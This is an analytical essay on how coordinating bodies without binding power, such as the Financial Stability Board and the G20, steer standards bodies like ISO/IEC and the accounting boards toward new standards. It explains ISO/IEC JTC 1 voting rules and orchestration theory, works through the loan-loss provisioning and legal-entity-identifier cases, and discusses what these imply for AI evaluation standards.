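# How bodies without binding power steer standards organisations toward safety standards

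## How standards bodies decide, and what an outsider can do

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way to make, measure, test or manage something, such as a shipping container or a software audit. The standards bodies that write and publish these documents choose their own subjects, and as a rule no minister, regulator or international forum can order them to take one up. Governments and others who want a standard for AI safety, or for AI evaluation (testing what a model or system can do, or how it behaves, by a stated method), therefore need a standards body to agree to write it.

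Many of the outsiders that make requests of standards bodies are coordinating bodies, which try to align the work of other organisations but have no legal power over the standards bodies. The best-known is the Financial Stability Board, a forum of finance ministries, central banks and regulators that pressed accounting standard-setters to change how banks record loan losses. Coordinating bodies rely on soft steering, which means influencing a standards body through requests, reporting, liaison, drafting or rewards instead of commands. Their success depends heavily on the standards body's voting rules.

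### The bodies and their members

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) works on most subjects, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) works on electrical and electronic technology. The members of both are national bodies, one per country. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), for example, represents the United States in ISO. A company or ministry that wants a say in an ISO text normally goes through its national body, which gathers the views of interested parties at home and casts the country's vote.

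ISO and IEC handle information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1, Information technology*, 35 national bodies participate in the committee, another 65 countries observe, and more than 4,500 experts do the work. Its subcommittee SC 42 covers artificial intelligence. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, a plenary in Vladivostok voted to create SC 42, the ISO and IEC management boards considered the plan in November 2017, and the subcommittee first met in April 2018. In late 2020, ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members of SC 42.

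CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their members are the national bodies of the EU countries and several neighbours. IEEE is a professional association of engineers, and individuals and companies take part in its standards work directly rather than through national delegations. The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its members are states, and companies have a secondary role. An outsider therefore needs to persuade governments at the ITU, engineers and firms at IEEE, and national bodies at ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC.

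A firm can ignore any of these organisations' standards until something else gives them force. A law can cite a standard, a customer can write it into a contract, or a regulator can accept it as evidence that a product is safe. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the regulation's purpose.

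"Adoption" can mean that a standards body publishes a text, that a regulator refers to it, or that firms use it. Any of these can happen without the others. Firms may work to a draft long before it is published, and a published standard may go unused, with no regulator or customer asking for it. When a coordinating body claims a standard's adoption as a success, the standard may only have been published. The votes described below decide only publication.

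### From proposal to publication

The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1, the common rulebook for technical work, set out the procedure. ISO/IEC (2026) issued the current edition in July 2026, and it came into force on 5 October. It replaces the supplement that JTC 1 had used until then, as ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026) announced. SC 42 therefore now follows the same procedure as any other committee for all its projects, including ISO/IEC 42119-8 on testing AI systems. Older standards followed earlier editions.

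National bodies join a committee as participating members (P-members), which must vote, or as observing members (O-members), which receive the documents and may comment. A P-member can abstain without losing its status, but if it misses a ballot it gets a reminder, and it becomes an O-member if it doesn't answer satisfactorily within four weeks.

Work begins with a new work item proposal, the document on which the committee votes to decide whether to start a standard. Only certain parties may submit one:

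- a national body
- the committee's own secretariat, or another committee
- an outside organisation in category A liaison, the highest grade of recognised partner
- the technical management board, which oversees technical work in ISO or IEC, or one of its advisory groups
- the chief executive, whose title in both organisations is Secretary-General

The proposer has to name a project leader and make every effort to attach a first working draft, or at least an outline. Members then vote by correspondence over 12 weeks, which the chair can shorten to eight. To pass, the proposal needs a yes from two-thirds of the P-members voting, and at least five of those who said yes must name experts to do the work, or four if the committee has fewer than 17 P-members. Abstentions and no votes without a written justification do not count. If the technical knowledge exists in only a very few member countries,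 the committee can ask the management board to let it proceed with fewer members naming experts. That exception could matter for tests of the most advanced AI models, since few countries have many people who have run such tests.

For subjects that are too immature, a committee can open a preliminary work item instead. This needs only a committee decision, but the item lapses after 24 months unless it has become a proposal.

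The experts next meet in a working group to write a working draft, which they work on until they reach consensus. Those whom national bodies appoint act in a personal capacity, so they have no formal duty to argue for their country's position at this stage. The group then sends a committee draft to all members for eight to 16 weeks of comment, and the committee must respond to every comment it receives.

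The committee stage ends when the chair judges that there is consensus, without a fixed vote. The Directives define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to be heard but cannot veto. If the chair is in doubt, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can settle the matter. The chair can also skip the stage if the working group already agrees. These powers make the chair important to an outsider.

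The enquiry draft goes to every national body, including those outside the committee, for a 12-week vote. It passes if two-thirds of the votes from P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If it passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee can send out a final draft for a six-week vote with the same thresholds, after which nobody may make technical changes.

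A standard that passes through every stage once spends 38 weeks in ballots and the comment period at their default lengths, plus the time needed for drafting and answering comments. A project that has not reached the final approval stage within 36 months is cancelled automatically, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. ISO (2026) told its committees in May that this single limit replaces several older development tracks.

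Committees also publish lesser documents that are easier to approve. A Technical Specification can contain requirements, like a full standard, and suits a subject that is still developing. It starts with the same proposal vote but skips the enquiry, so national bodies outside the committee have no say and the one-quarter limit on no votes doesn't apply. A Publicly Available Specification answers an urgent market need and passes by simple majority, but the committee must convert it into another kind of document within six years or it is withdrawn. A Technical Report also needs a simple majority, and can contain only information, not requirements or recommendations.

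| Document | Vote to start | Vote to publish | Yes votes needed if 30 P-members and nobody else vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | two-thirds, plus experts | two-thirds of P-members, and at most a quarter of all votes against | 23 |
| Technical Specification | two-thirds, plus experts | two-thirds of P-members | 20 |
| Publicly Available Specification written by the committee | simple majority, plus experts | simple majority of P-members | 16 |
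| Technical Report | simple majority, plus experts | simple majority of P-members | 16 |

A Technical Specification is often the better choice for someone in a hurry. It can include the same test method as a standard, and blocking it at the last ballot takes 11 votes out of 30, compared with eight for a standard.

### A worked vote

In a hypothetical committee of 36 P-members, roughly the size of JTC 1, 30 members vote yes or no on a proposal for a standard on AI evaluation, and six abstain. Each member voting no gives a written reason. The proposal needs yes votes from two-thirds of the 30, which is 20, and at least five of the members voting yes must name experts.

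An outsider without a vote therefore has to persuade 20 national bodies to vote yes, and five of them to provide an expert as well. Providing an expert costs more than voting, because somebody has to pay for the expert's time on a multi-year project. If 20 bodies vote yes but only four offer experts, the proposal fails. The proposer can still ask, within two weeks, for an extra four-week ballot to find a fifth among those that voted yes.

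The arithmetic has a useful shortcut. If *Y* is the number of yes votes and *N* the number of no votes that count, the two-thirds rule is

*Y* / (*Y* + *N*) ≥ 2/3, which is the same as *Y* ≥ 2*N*.

A proposal needs at least two yes votes for every no vote, and abstentions are not counted. One with 18 votes in favour and 12 against therefore fails, but if three of the opponents abstain instead, it passes by 18 to 9. An outsider who cannot persuade a sceptical national body to vote yes may still be able to persuade it to abstain. The Directives encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack consensus at home or expert input.

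At the enquiry stage, the one-quarter rule raises the threshold to *Y* ≥ 3*N*. If the same 30 members vote and nobody else does, the draft can pass with at most seven no votes, so it needs 23 in favour. If 20 members support the draft and ten oppose it, its supporters must convert three opponents or persuade four to abstain.

But national bodies outside the committee can also vote at this stage. If 20 of them vote and all say yes, the draft passes by 40 to ten, even though the split inside the committee hasn't changed. If all 20 vote no, the draft fails even with the committee's unanimous support, because 20 of the 50 votes are against it. The second case is far-fetched, but it shows why a campaign that talks only to committee members can fail at a late stage.

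Outsiders have to do most of their persuading within member countries. Delegations from 25 P-members, well short of the full membership, attended the JTC 1 plenary in São Paulo in May 2026 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Members vote on proposals by correspondence anyway, after consulting at home.

### What liaison allows

Liaison is a recognised status that lets an outside organisation follow a committee's work and contribute to it. It comes in three categories, none of which carries a vote.

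Category A is the most useful. Category A organisations receive the committee's documents, attend its meetings and may submit new work item proposals. They may also appoint experts to working groups, and those experts may lead a project or chair the group. Category B, open only to intergovernmental organisations, gives access to documents and the right to observe meetings. Category C admits an organisation to one working group, where its representatives participate fully in drafting but cannot lead. They can attend the committee's meetings only as observers and by express invitation. Neither category B nor category C organisations may propose work. Committees should treat comments from a category A or B organisation like those of a national body, which matters because committees have a duty to respond to all of them.

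Admission also requires approval by two-thirds of the P-members voting, after ISO or IEC has consulted the national body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters. An applicant for category A must be a non-profit legal entity with a membership open worldwide or across a broad region, relevant expertise, and a process for reaching consensus among its own stakeholders. An informal network of government offices could be ineligible simply because it is not a legal entity. Category C does not require applicants to be legal entities and is open even to temporary organisations, but applicants must be non-profit and multinational, with people, companies or countries as members, and have a consensus process.

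The ISO/IEC JTC 1 record from São Paulo lists the European Commission, the ITU's standards arm and the industry association Ecma International among the committee's liaison organisations and submitters of outside specifications. Even a category A liaison organisation that supplies the proposal, the draft and the project leader cannot fill the quota of five experts, because only commitments from participating members (P-members) count.

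### Six levers

A coordinating body has six ways to act on this procedure, and they bear on it at different points.

An outside organisation can use a request to influence a committee's work before the first vote. When a committee sets its work programme, it must consider requests for standards from organisations outside ISO and IEC, but it need not do more. A request reaches a ballot only if somebody with the right to propose takes it up. The technical management board and the Secretary-General both have that right and need not wait for a national body, so a letter to ISO's head office can do more than one to the committee. The outcome still depends on the 20 votes. Since October 2026 a proposal should fit the committee's strategic business plan or explain why it does not, although ISO (2026) assured committees that a departure from the plan is no obstacle to approval. If an outsider gets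 a subject into the plan while the committee is writing it, the eventual proposer will not have to explain a departure.

Reporting back means that a standards body tells a coordinating body what it has done about agreed priorities. Within ISO and IEC, working groups report to committees, and the head offices report to the management boards. The stages described above include no duty to report to an outside requester, so the standards body has to agree to it. If it doesn't, an outsider can send its own observer. The ITU does this, and its liaison officer wrote ITU's *Report of the ISO/IEC JTC 1 Plenary (November 2024 and May 2025)* (2025) for colleagues there. Reports don't change votes, but they can affect the pace of work, because a committee must set target dates for each draft and missing one is more embarrassing when outsiders are watching.

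Liaison status lets an outsider take part during the working and committee drafts, when experts settle most of the technical content. It gives the outsider more influence over a standard's wording than over whether the project exists, except in category A, where the outsider can also propose a project itself.

Supplying a draft saves work, because the proposer needs a first text anyway and a working group that starts from a decent one tends to argue about amendments instead of where to begin. An outsider that has already published its document can also use what the Directives call the adoption process ("adoption" here means a route to publication, which is narrower than the three senses above). A P-member, the committee's secretariat or a category A partner proposes the existing text, with the original publisher's consent. If two-thirds of the P-members voting agree in a four-week ballot,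 the chair can send the text directly to the enquiry vote. An organisation that expects to bring several texts can apply to become a Recognized Submitter, initially for two years, and then make such proposals itself.

This shortcut takes 16 weeks of voting. It skips the proposal, the working draft and the committee draft, and with them most of the chances national experts would have had to rewrite the text. If their comments at enquiry call for immediate technical changes, the adoption process stops, and the text enters the ordinary procedure only if its sponsor chose that option at the start. An outsider with a finished evaluation method has to decide whether speed and keeping its own wording matter more than the sense of ownership that national bodies gain by drafting. The same document could also become a Publicly Available Specification if the chair decides to open an eight-week ballot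 and the document wins a simple majority.

A reward for adopting a standard changes what voters expect from the procedure without changing the procedure itself. If a regulator promises to accept compliance with the future standard as evidence of compliance with the law, firms have a reason to urge their national body to vote yes, and a stronger reason to pay for an expert. I expect the largest effect on the expert quota, where supporters can most easily promise help without providing it.

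A regulator can also threaten to write its own rule, or to take its draft to IEEE, if ISO does not act. National bodies that want the international text to be the one that counts then have a reason to hurry. But if a committee finds that a standard will arrive too late and that the market will have settled on an alternative, the Directives oblige it to cancel the project or turn it into another type of document. A credible rival may therefore lead to a quick Technical Specification or to no document at all.

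### Orchestration, and how it differs from delegation

Political scientists call this way of governing orchestration. *Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) defines it as enlisting an intermediary, on a voluntary basis, to pursue a goal that both parties share. The orchestrator works through the intermediary to change the behaviour of a target. With AI standards, the orchestrator would be the coordinating body, the intermediary would be the standards body, and the targets would be the companies that build or sell AI systems.

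Orchestration gives less control than delegation. A principal who delegates gives an agent conditional authority, pays for the work, monitors it and can take the authority back. An orchestrator lacks this control and offers support instead. Support may be material, such as money or staff, or what Abbott and colleagues call ideational, such as guidance, formal approval or political endorsement. The orchestrator can attach conditions to this support, which gives it modest influence over what the intermediary does. *Orchestration*, the opening chapter of a 2015 book by the same four scholars, classifies orchestration as indirect and soft, delegation as indirect and hard, ordinary hierarchy as direct and hard, and collaboration with the targets themselves as direct and soft.

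Because of this difference, principals and orchestrators tend to have different problems. A principal can hire the most capable agent and rely on the contract to control it, so the usual problem is that the agent slacks. Abbott and colleagues cite cities that contracted out their water supply from the 1980s and later took it back after finding that many suppliers neglected maintenance. An orchestrator has to choose partners for their goals and accept whatever abilities they have. In post-war Kosovo, foreign donors who wanted ethnic reconciliation found willing partners in multi-ethnic civic groups, but these groups had little political influence because people on every side of the ethnic divide despised them.

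Orchestration can therefore succeed only if an intermediary already shares the goal and can do the job, or could with support. The orchestrator must be able to tell which candidates qualify. The task must not expose the intermediary to a high risk of serious loss on the orchestrator's behalf. Renaissance Italian cities, for example, could not get their hired captains to risk ruin in battle. Orchestration has an advantage over delegation when the intermediary's value lies in its independence, as it does when the orchestrator wants to borrow expertise or legitimacy.

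Standards bodies meet the last condition well. Trade law gives international standards a special status, and the WTO's tests for whether a standard is international include openness, impartiality and consensus. A coordinating body that could dictate ISO's texts would weaken their claim to that status. The supply of suitable partners is more of a problem, because few organisations can publish a standard that most countries recognise, and an orchestrator with only one realistic partner has little bargaining power.

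The theory also treats the intermediary as a single actor that is either willing or unwilling, which fits ISO badly. The Secretary-General may sincerely endorse a request and still lack the support of 20 national bodies, or of five that can spare experts. Abbott and colleagues separate willingness from capability, and an ISO ballot requires both. If its request is refused, a coordinating body should find out which was missing. Endorsements and promised rewards can win votes, but a shortage of people who know how to test AI models calls for money, training or a finished draft.

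Abbott and colleagues describe two further ways orchestration can decay. An intermediary can lose interest and leave openly, or it can stay and make only symbolic gestures. In ISO, such a gesture might be a preliminary work item that expires after two years or a Technical Report with no requirements, though either can also be a genuine first step on a new subject. Where delegation is impossible, they apply a lenient test, comparing even weak orchestration with no governance at all. A regulator with its own powers should apply a stricter test, because it could spend the 36 months a committee has to develop a standard on writing a rule instead.

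## The Financial Stability Board and the accounting rules for loan losses

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an orchestrator in Abbott and colleagues' sense. Its members include authorities from 24 jurisdictions and the European Union, as well as the international bodies that write rules for banks, insurers, securities markets and company accounts. In April 2009 the FSB's predecessor and the G20, a group of large economies whose leaders had begun meeting to deal with the financial crisis, asked two accounting boards to make banks recognise loan losses earlier and to move towards a single set of standards. The boards met the first request several years late and never met the second.

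The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), which companies in more than 100 countries use. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for American companies. Each board is a small group of appointed members who vote on the text, so an outsider has far fewer people to persuade than in an ISO committee.

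### How the FSB steers

The FSB grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which the G7 countries set up in 1999 after financial crises in Mexico and East Asia. In its first decade the forum had little influence over standards. According to Pagliari (2013), in *Governing Financial Stability*, this was because the standards bodies did not want to lose autonomy, and the United States and others preferred the forum to be a place to talk. The crisis of 2007 made the forum more useful to them. In April 2008 it issued 67 recommendations, often with deadlines, and the G20 leaders largely followed its plan at their first summit that November. In London in April 2009 the leaders enlarged the forum, widened its mandate and renamed it the FSB.

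Timothy Geithner, then US Treasury Secretary, described the new Financial Stability Board (FSB) as a fourth pillar of global economic governance, alongside the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the World Trade Organization (WTO). Quaglia (2024), in *Book Review*, considers this an exaggeration. As Pagliari points out, the FSB lacks the staff and money of the IMF and the World Bank, and it lacks the WTO's power to make enforceable agreements.

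The Financial Stability Board (FSB) operates under a Charter that it revised in June 2012 and the G20 leaders endorsed at their Los Cabos summit (Financial Stability Board, 2012). Under Article 2(1)(e), the FSB undertakes "joint strategic reviews" of the standards bodies' work to keep it timely, coordinated and focused on priorities, and to find gaps. The FSB's Steering Committee conducts these reviews with the bodies concerned (Article 12(3)(d)), so each standards body helps review its own work. Under Article 6(3), the standards bodies also report on their work to the FSB, on the understanding that they stay independent and still answer to their existing overseers.

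The chairs of the main standards bodies also sit in the Plenary, the FSB's only decision-making body, with central bank governors, heads of regulators and deputy finance ministers. The Plenary decides by consensus, so a chair who thinks a request is unworkable can object before the FSB makes it. The FSB reports on progress to the G20's finance ministers, central bank governors and leaders, which links a technical committee's timetable to a summit's agenda.

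Under Article 23, the Financial Stability Board's Charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and the *FSB Procedural Guidelines* (2021) extend the same disclaimer to the Board's decisions. In the *Report to the G20 Los Cabos Summit on Strengthening FSB Capacity, Resources* (2012), the Board's members considered a treaty-based organisation, judged it inappropriate "at this juncture", and recommended an association under Swiss law, with money and staff support from the Bank for International Settlements in Basel.

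The Charter also limits what the FSB can threaten. Article 2(3) allows it to develop standards itself where no other international body has responsibility, or where an issue cuts across sectors. It has often used this power, and Pagliari finds that during the crisis it came to develop more standards and recommendations than the other standards bodies, on subjects such as bankers' pay and shadow banking. But the IASB was already responsible for international accounting standards, so the FSB could not credibly threaten to write the loan-loss rule if the accounting boards failed to.

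The list of members annexed to the Charter includes the IASB but not the FASB, which is a national body. The American members were the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC has legal authority over the accounts of listed companies and recognises the FASB's standards for that purpose.

### What reporting back adds

Reporting influences standards bodies through its audience and timing rather than the threat of punishment. A body that has promised something by a certain date must explain any delay to ministers and central bankers, some of whom run the regulators that use its standards. It must do so when they meet, even if it would prefer another time. Under the FSB's guidelines, the Plenary meets in person at least twice a year and discusses papers for the G20 at least seven days before the ministers or leaders meet. The chairs of the standards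 bodies hold regular calls about their work programmes. Pagliari describes how, during the crisis, the FSB also began publishing visual summaries of each body's progress against the G20's deadlines, so that outsiders could see which bodies were late.

Reports also help the people who made the request see what is delaying it. If a ministry hears just that "convergence" is behind schedule, it can only repeat the request. If it learns that two boards have finished most of their joint projects and are stuck on one, it can focus on that one or reconsider whether the request made sense.

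Reporting can help a standards body that already wants to act. Article 6(3) describes the purpose as strengthening "support for strong standard setting" through broader accountability. If banks object, the body's chair can point out that the G20 expects an answer by the next summit. Reporting is much less useful to a chair who disagrees with the request, and such a chair can use the report to explain why the work will take longer.

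Such a report can also turn into a negotiation. The standards body knows more about the work than the ministers, who cannot independently judge whether another six months is necessary. Pagliari concludes that no clear hierarchy between the FSB and the standards bodies emerged from the crisis, and cites the political scientist Shawn Donnelly's view that the relationship was more about building consensus than giving instructions. The loan-loss project shows how this worked over several years.

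### The request

Before the crisis, both boards used an incurred-loss model. A bank set money aside for a bad loan only after an event, such as a missed payment, that made a loss likely. It could not make a provision because it expected some borrowers to fail in the next recession. Provisions therefore stayed low in good years and rose steeply in bad ones, when banks were already short of capital. Banks then cut lending, which deepened the recession and caused more defaults. Regulators call this feedback procyclicality.

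The Financial Stability Forum (2009) set out its response on 2 April, in a report on procyclicality. It made two recommendations to the boards. First, they should issue a statement reminding banks and auditors that the existing standards already required judgement, because banks had not always used the room they had. Secondly, they should reconsider the incurred-loss model itself, "on an expedited basis", and set up a group of advisers on technical issues. The forum suggested three alternatives for them to analyse:

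- fair value, which records a loan at what it would fetch in a sale
- expected loss, which provides for the defaults that a bank foresees
- dynamic provisioning, which builds a reserve in good years for use in bad ones

The accounting boards, the IASB and the FASB, had helped to prepare these recommendations by taking part in the forum's working groups, which spent nine months on the report. Two American officials co-chaired the group on provisioning: Kathleen Casey, an SEC commissioner, and John Dugan, who supervised national banks as Comptroller of the Currency. The boards would draft any new standard themselves, but the request did not surprise them.

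The forum also asked the Basel Committee, which writes international capital rules for banks, to remove features of those rules that discouraged provisions. Under the standardised approach, for example, a bank could count provisions towards its capital only up to 1.25 percentage points. The request was sensible because an accounting board can require larger provisions, but only the capital rules determine whether a cautious bank is penalised for making them.

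On the same day, the G20 leaders agreed in their *Declaration on Strengthening the Financial System* (2009) that accounting standard setters "should take action by the end of 2009" on several points. These included strengthening the recognition of loan-loss provisions by using a broader range of credit information, making "significant progress towards a single set of high quality global accounting standards", and better involving bank regulators and emerging markets in the IASB's work, within "the independent accounting standard setting process". Governance Across Borders' *Accounting at the G20 London Summit* (2009) noted that such subjects seldom reach heads of government.

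The summit's papers also assigned responsibility for convergence. *G20 leaders support global accounting standards* (2009), a report from IAS Plus, the accounting firm Deloitte's news service, quotes a recommendation that lists the IASB as the responsible body, autumn 2009 as the timeline and the enlarged forum as the monitor.

The Council of the European Union also wanted earlier recognition, and soon announced its support for provisions that banks would deduct from profits in good times (Hamilton, 2009, *European Union Council Urges the Reduction of Pro-Cycality on Many Fronts*). A better loan-loss standard would also answer some of the criticism the boards faced from people who said accounting rules had made the crisis worse. The IASB stood to gain more from convergence, because the SEC was then considering whether American companies should use IASB standards.

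### The deadlines move

The end-2009 deadline soon gave way to a later one. In early September the finance ministers listed loan-loss provisioning among the subjects for convergence, in a communiqué archived by the G20 Research Group. Later that month, at Pittsburgh, the leaders asked the boards to "redouble their efforts" and finish their convergence project by June 2011 (IAS Plus, *G20 call for global standards by 2011*, 2009). By the end of the year the IASB had published a proposal on loan losses, but no standard.

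In June 2010 the chairmen of the two boards, Sir David Tweedie of the IASB and Robert Herz of the FASB, wrote to the G20 that they would miss the new date as well for some projects. According to Accountancy Age's *IASB writes to G20 to delay deadline* (2010), they expected to complete many projects on time but had moved a few into the second half of 2011. Three weeks later they sent the leaders a progress report, which according to *FASB-IASB Update G20 Leaders With Progress Report On Convergence* (2010) put a few items back to 2012 or beyond.

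The boards' explanation had some merit, because companies, auditors and investors had complained that they could not study and comment on so many drafts at once. According to The Accountant, the boards responded by limiting themselves to four significant drafts a quarter, while still aiming to finish the most urgent projects by June 2011. They could not fully meet the G20's request for speed while also following the independent process, including public consultation, that the G20 had promised to respect.

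At Toronto later that month, the leaders called for a single set of standards for the fourth time in less than two years. The Journal of Accountancy observed that they also appeared to accept the boards' new date, the end of 2011. They repeated that date at Seoul in November. By then the G20 was in effect announcing a deadline chosen by the boards.

In April 2011 the finance ministers tried to supervise the boards more closely by agreeing to review their progress at the next meeting (IAS Plus, *G20 finance ministers will watch convergence efforts*, 2011). In the same week Tweedie and Leslie Seidman, Herz's successor, conceded that several projects would need more time. At Cannes in November, the leaders singled out financial instruments, which include loans, and requested a report on the whole convergence project by April 2012 (IAS Plus, *G20 reiterates commitment to global standards, focuses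 on financial instruments*, 2011).

This was more precise than the earlier appeals, which suggests that the G20 had learned from the progress reports where the difficulty lay. But the difficulty remained, and in mid-2012 the FASB stopped work on the joint loan-loss model and began to develop its own. CLMR's *Financial Stability Board reports to G20 on progress of financial regulatory reforms* summarises a letter in which the FSB's chair continued to stress the importance of completing convergence. The G20 leaders repeated the call at St Petersburg in September 2013, according to IAS Plus' *G20 continues calls for convergence* (2013).

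### Two answers to one request

The IASB published the final version of its standard, IFRS 9, in July 2014, five years and three months after the London summit. The FASB published its own, Accounting Standards Update 2016-13, in June 2016, seven years and two months after the summit. IFRS 9 took effect in 2018, and the US rule in 2020 for most large listed companies. The request therefore took nearly nine years to affect banks' accounts under IFRS 9 and more than ten under the US rule.

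Both standards replace incurred losses with expected losses, but they differ in how much of the expected loss a bank recognises when it makes a loan. Under IFRS 9, the bank first recognises the losses it expects from defaults that could happen within the next 12 months. If the risk of default rises significantly after the loan begins, the bank recognises the losses expected over the loan's remaining life. Under the US rule, it recognises expected lifetime losses from the start.

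Leaving out discounting, and assuming that the balance stays the same, the calculation is

allowance = amount of the loan × probability of default × share lost on default.

For example, a bank might lend 1,000,000 to a borrower with a 1% chance of default within 12 months and a 5% chance over the life of the loan, and expect to lose 40% of the money in a default. Under IFRS 9, the initial allowance is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.40, or 4,000. Under the US rule, it is 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.40, or 20,000. The 12-month figure includes the entire loss from a default in that period, even if part of that loss would come years later.

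Suppose the economy then weakens and the chance of default over the loan's remaining life rises to 15%. If this counts as a significant increase in risk, both banks now need an allowance of 60,000.

| | Incurred-loss model | IFRS 9 | US rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance on a new loan | 0 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Allowance after the risk rises | 0, unless a loss event has occurred | 60,000 | 60,000 |
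| Extra charge against profit when the risk rises | 0 | 56,000 | 40,000 |

The US bank has taken more of the loss early and takes a smaller charge in the downturn, which is closer to what the G20 wanted when it called for banks to build up buffers in good times. But under the American rule, a bank that makes 10,000 such loans must set aside 200 million at once, compared with 40 million under IFRS 9, and that may discourage it from lending just as a recovery begins.

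American and international standards on loan losses arguably moved further apart. In 2009 the forum found that banks' provisions varied widely, but it attributed this to how banks applied the rules rather than to differences between the two sets of standards, which both used the incurred-loss model. After seven years of work towards a single set, the same new loan could need an allowance five times as large under American standards as under international ones.

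### Why only half succeeded

Either board could recognise losses earlier without the other's consent. The G20 and the forum had also left the method open. They asked for a broader range of credit information and a review of alternatives, and both the 12-month approach and the lifetime approach met that request. This openness made the request easier to accept, but also made incompatible responses more likely. Asking SC 42 for "a standard on AI evaluation" would carry the same risk if IEEE received a similar request. Each could publish a sound test, but a model's results under one might be of little use in predicting its results under the other.

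A single standard required the boards to agree on a method, but they disagreed about what an allowance is for. The IASB's main concern was that a lender already charges for expected losses through the interest rate. If the 5% chance of default in the example is spread evenly over five years, the bank needs roughly 4,000 a year in extra interest to cover it. Recognising 20,000 on the first day, before any of that interest arrives, makes a fairly priced loan look unprofitable. The 12-month allowance is a rough compromise that avoids most of this effect. The FASB argued that an allowance should cover all the losses a bank expects, and that there is no economic basis for including a default expected in month 12 but excluding one expected in month 13.

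The boards tried to agree on a common approach. After separate proposals in 2009 and 2010, they published a joint one in January 2011 and then worked on a model that sorted loans into three groups by how far their credit quality had fallen. American companies and auditors told the FASB that this model would be hard to understand, operate and audit. The FASB abandoned it and in December 2012 proposed recognising expected lifetime losses on all loans. The IASB kept the main idea of the joint model and published its own proposal three months later.

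Each board was listening to its own constituency. American bank supervisors and many American investors had long watched closely whether allowances were large enough. The IASB had to satisfy users in many countries with different banking systems, so it had less reason to give the American view priority. The G20 could ask both boards to compromise, but it could not compensate either for annoying the regular users of its standards.

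Both sides also had less to gain from converging. In July 2012 the SEC's staff finished a long study of international standards without recommending that the United States adopt them. That removed the prospect of US adoption, which would have been the best reason for both sides to make further concessions. It may not have caused the FASB's withdrawal, which came at about the same time for separate reasons.

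The American president joined every one of the G20 leaders' calls for convergence, and the American government was the only one that could have enforced half of the request at home. The SEC, an FSB member, could have refused to recognise a separate American standard, but it chose not to. This was the strongest means of enforcement the G20 left unused. For a coordinating body, that is a more serious failure than the FASB's absence from the Plenary, since the FASB had been reporting to the G20 anyway.

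### Politicians and independent boards

In *The Financial Stability Board: The New Politics of International Financial Regulation* (2013), the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis argues that the FSB lets elected politicians shape international financial standards, which independent regulators had largely set on their own before the crisis. *The Financial Stability Board* (2013), an article in a Harvard law journal, similarly describes the new board as strengthening ties between technical regulators and finance ministers.

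The FSB's structure supports this reading. Finance ministries sit in the Plenary with regulators, and G20 leaders provide much of the agenda. In January 2012 the FSB rebuilt its Steering Committee, adding 11 seats and bringing in representatives of several governments' executive branches, including those of the five countries with the most systemically important financial sectors. The FSB's report to the Los Cabos summit recommends preserving "the nexus between the political level and regulatory policy making". The FSB's members evidently considered political influence a strength of the organisation.

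There is a good democratic argument for this kind of steering. Voters paid for the bank rescues, and the experts who wrote the rules had not prevented the need for them. Someone who answers to voters should be able to tell a standards body that a subject has become urgent. The loan-loss request conveyed that urgency without prescribing a solution.

The objection is that accounts exist to give investors a true picture of a company, and politicians sometimes prefer a more flattering one. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, the IASB skipped its usual public consultation and allowed banks to reclassify some assets so that falling market prices would no longer reduce their reported profits. The G20's 2009 request was for earlier recognition of losses, the opposite aim, but it too put political pressure on the standard-setter. Even well-meant requests can distort accounts.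 A bank supervisor may want a reserve that smooths profits over the cycle, for example, but this makes it harder for investors to see how the bank did this year.

Under Article 6(3) of the FSB's Charter, reporting to the FSB "should not undermine the independence of the standard setting process", and the standards bodies keep their existing lines of accountability. Article 23 deprives the whole Charter of legal force, so a board that felt bullied by the FSB could not enforce this guarantee in court.

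The boards' main protection was their sole power to vote on and publish their standards. They used this power when they moved the deadlines and when they chose a method. Neither standard includes dynamic provisioning, the forum's third suggestion and the one that suited supervisors best. Both boards told banks to estimate, at the date of the accounts, the losses they expected, and left it to bank regulators to require extra reserves for the next recession.

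## Two requests to ISO: company identifiers and armed guards on ships

At their Cannes summit in November 2011, the G20 leaders again pressed the accounting boards about loans. They also called for a legal entity identifier (LEI), a code that identifies each party to a financial transaction. ISO published a standard for the code less than seven months later. In May 2012 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, asked ISO for a standard on private armed guards aboard merchant ships, and ISO published one by the end of the year.

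IMO deserves much of the credit for the standard on armed guards. ISO had drafted the company identifier code about eight months before the G20's Cannes summit, so the G20 deserves very little credit for it.

### Why banks had no common code

In an example from the Financial Stability Board's *A Global Legal Entity Identifier for Financial Markets* (2012), a computer may read "JP Morgan", "JPM" and "J.P.Morgan" as three different firms. A regulator calculating how much the market would lose if the bank failed then gets the wrong total. Banks spent large sums cleaning up such records and could not reconcile their private systems with one another.

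The industry had tried many times to agree on a code, and the FSB blamed two obstacles for the failures. Each firm wanted everyone else to adopt the system it already used, since that would cost it least. The first firms to register would also gain almost nothing until others joined. The FSB therefore expected that regulators would have to require the code in some reports.

### The request that came first

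In July 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created the Office of Financial Research within the US Treasury and let it standardise the data that financial companies report to it. That November, the office's *Statement on Legal Entity Identification for Financial Contracts* (2010) said that the office planned to make an identifier mandatory in the data it collected if a satisfactory one existed by 15 July 2011.

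The office listed 11 features it wanted in the standard. An international consensus body, such as ISO, had to develop and maintain it. Each legal entity would have one code for life, and the code would hold almost no information, because names and addresses change. Nobody could restrict the code's use by contract. The office had no authority over ISO, but it had authority over the firms that would use the standard, so it could offer a reward that the G20 never offered the accounting boards.

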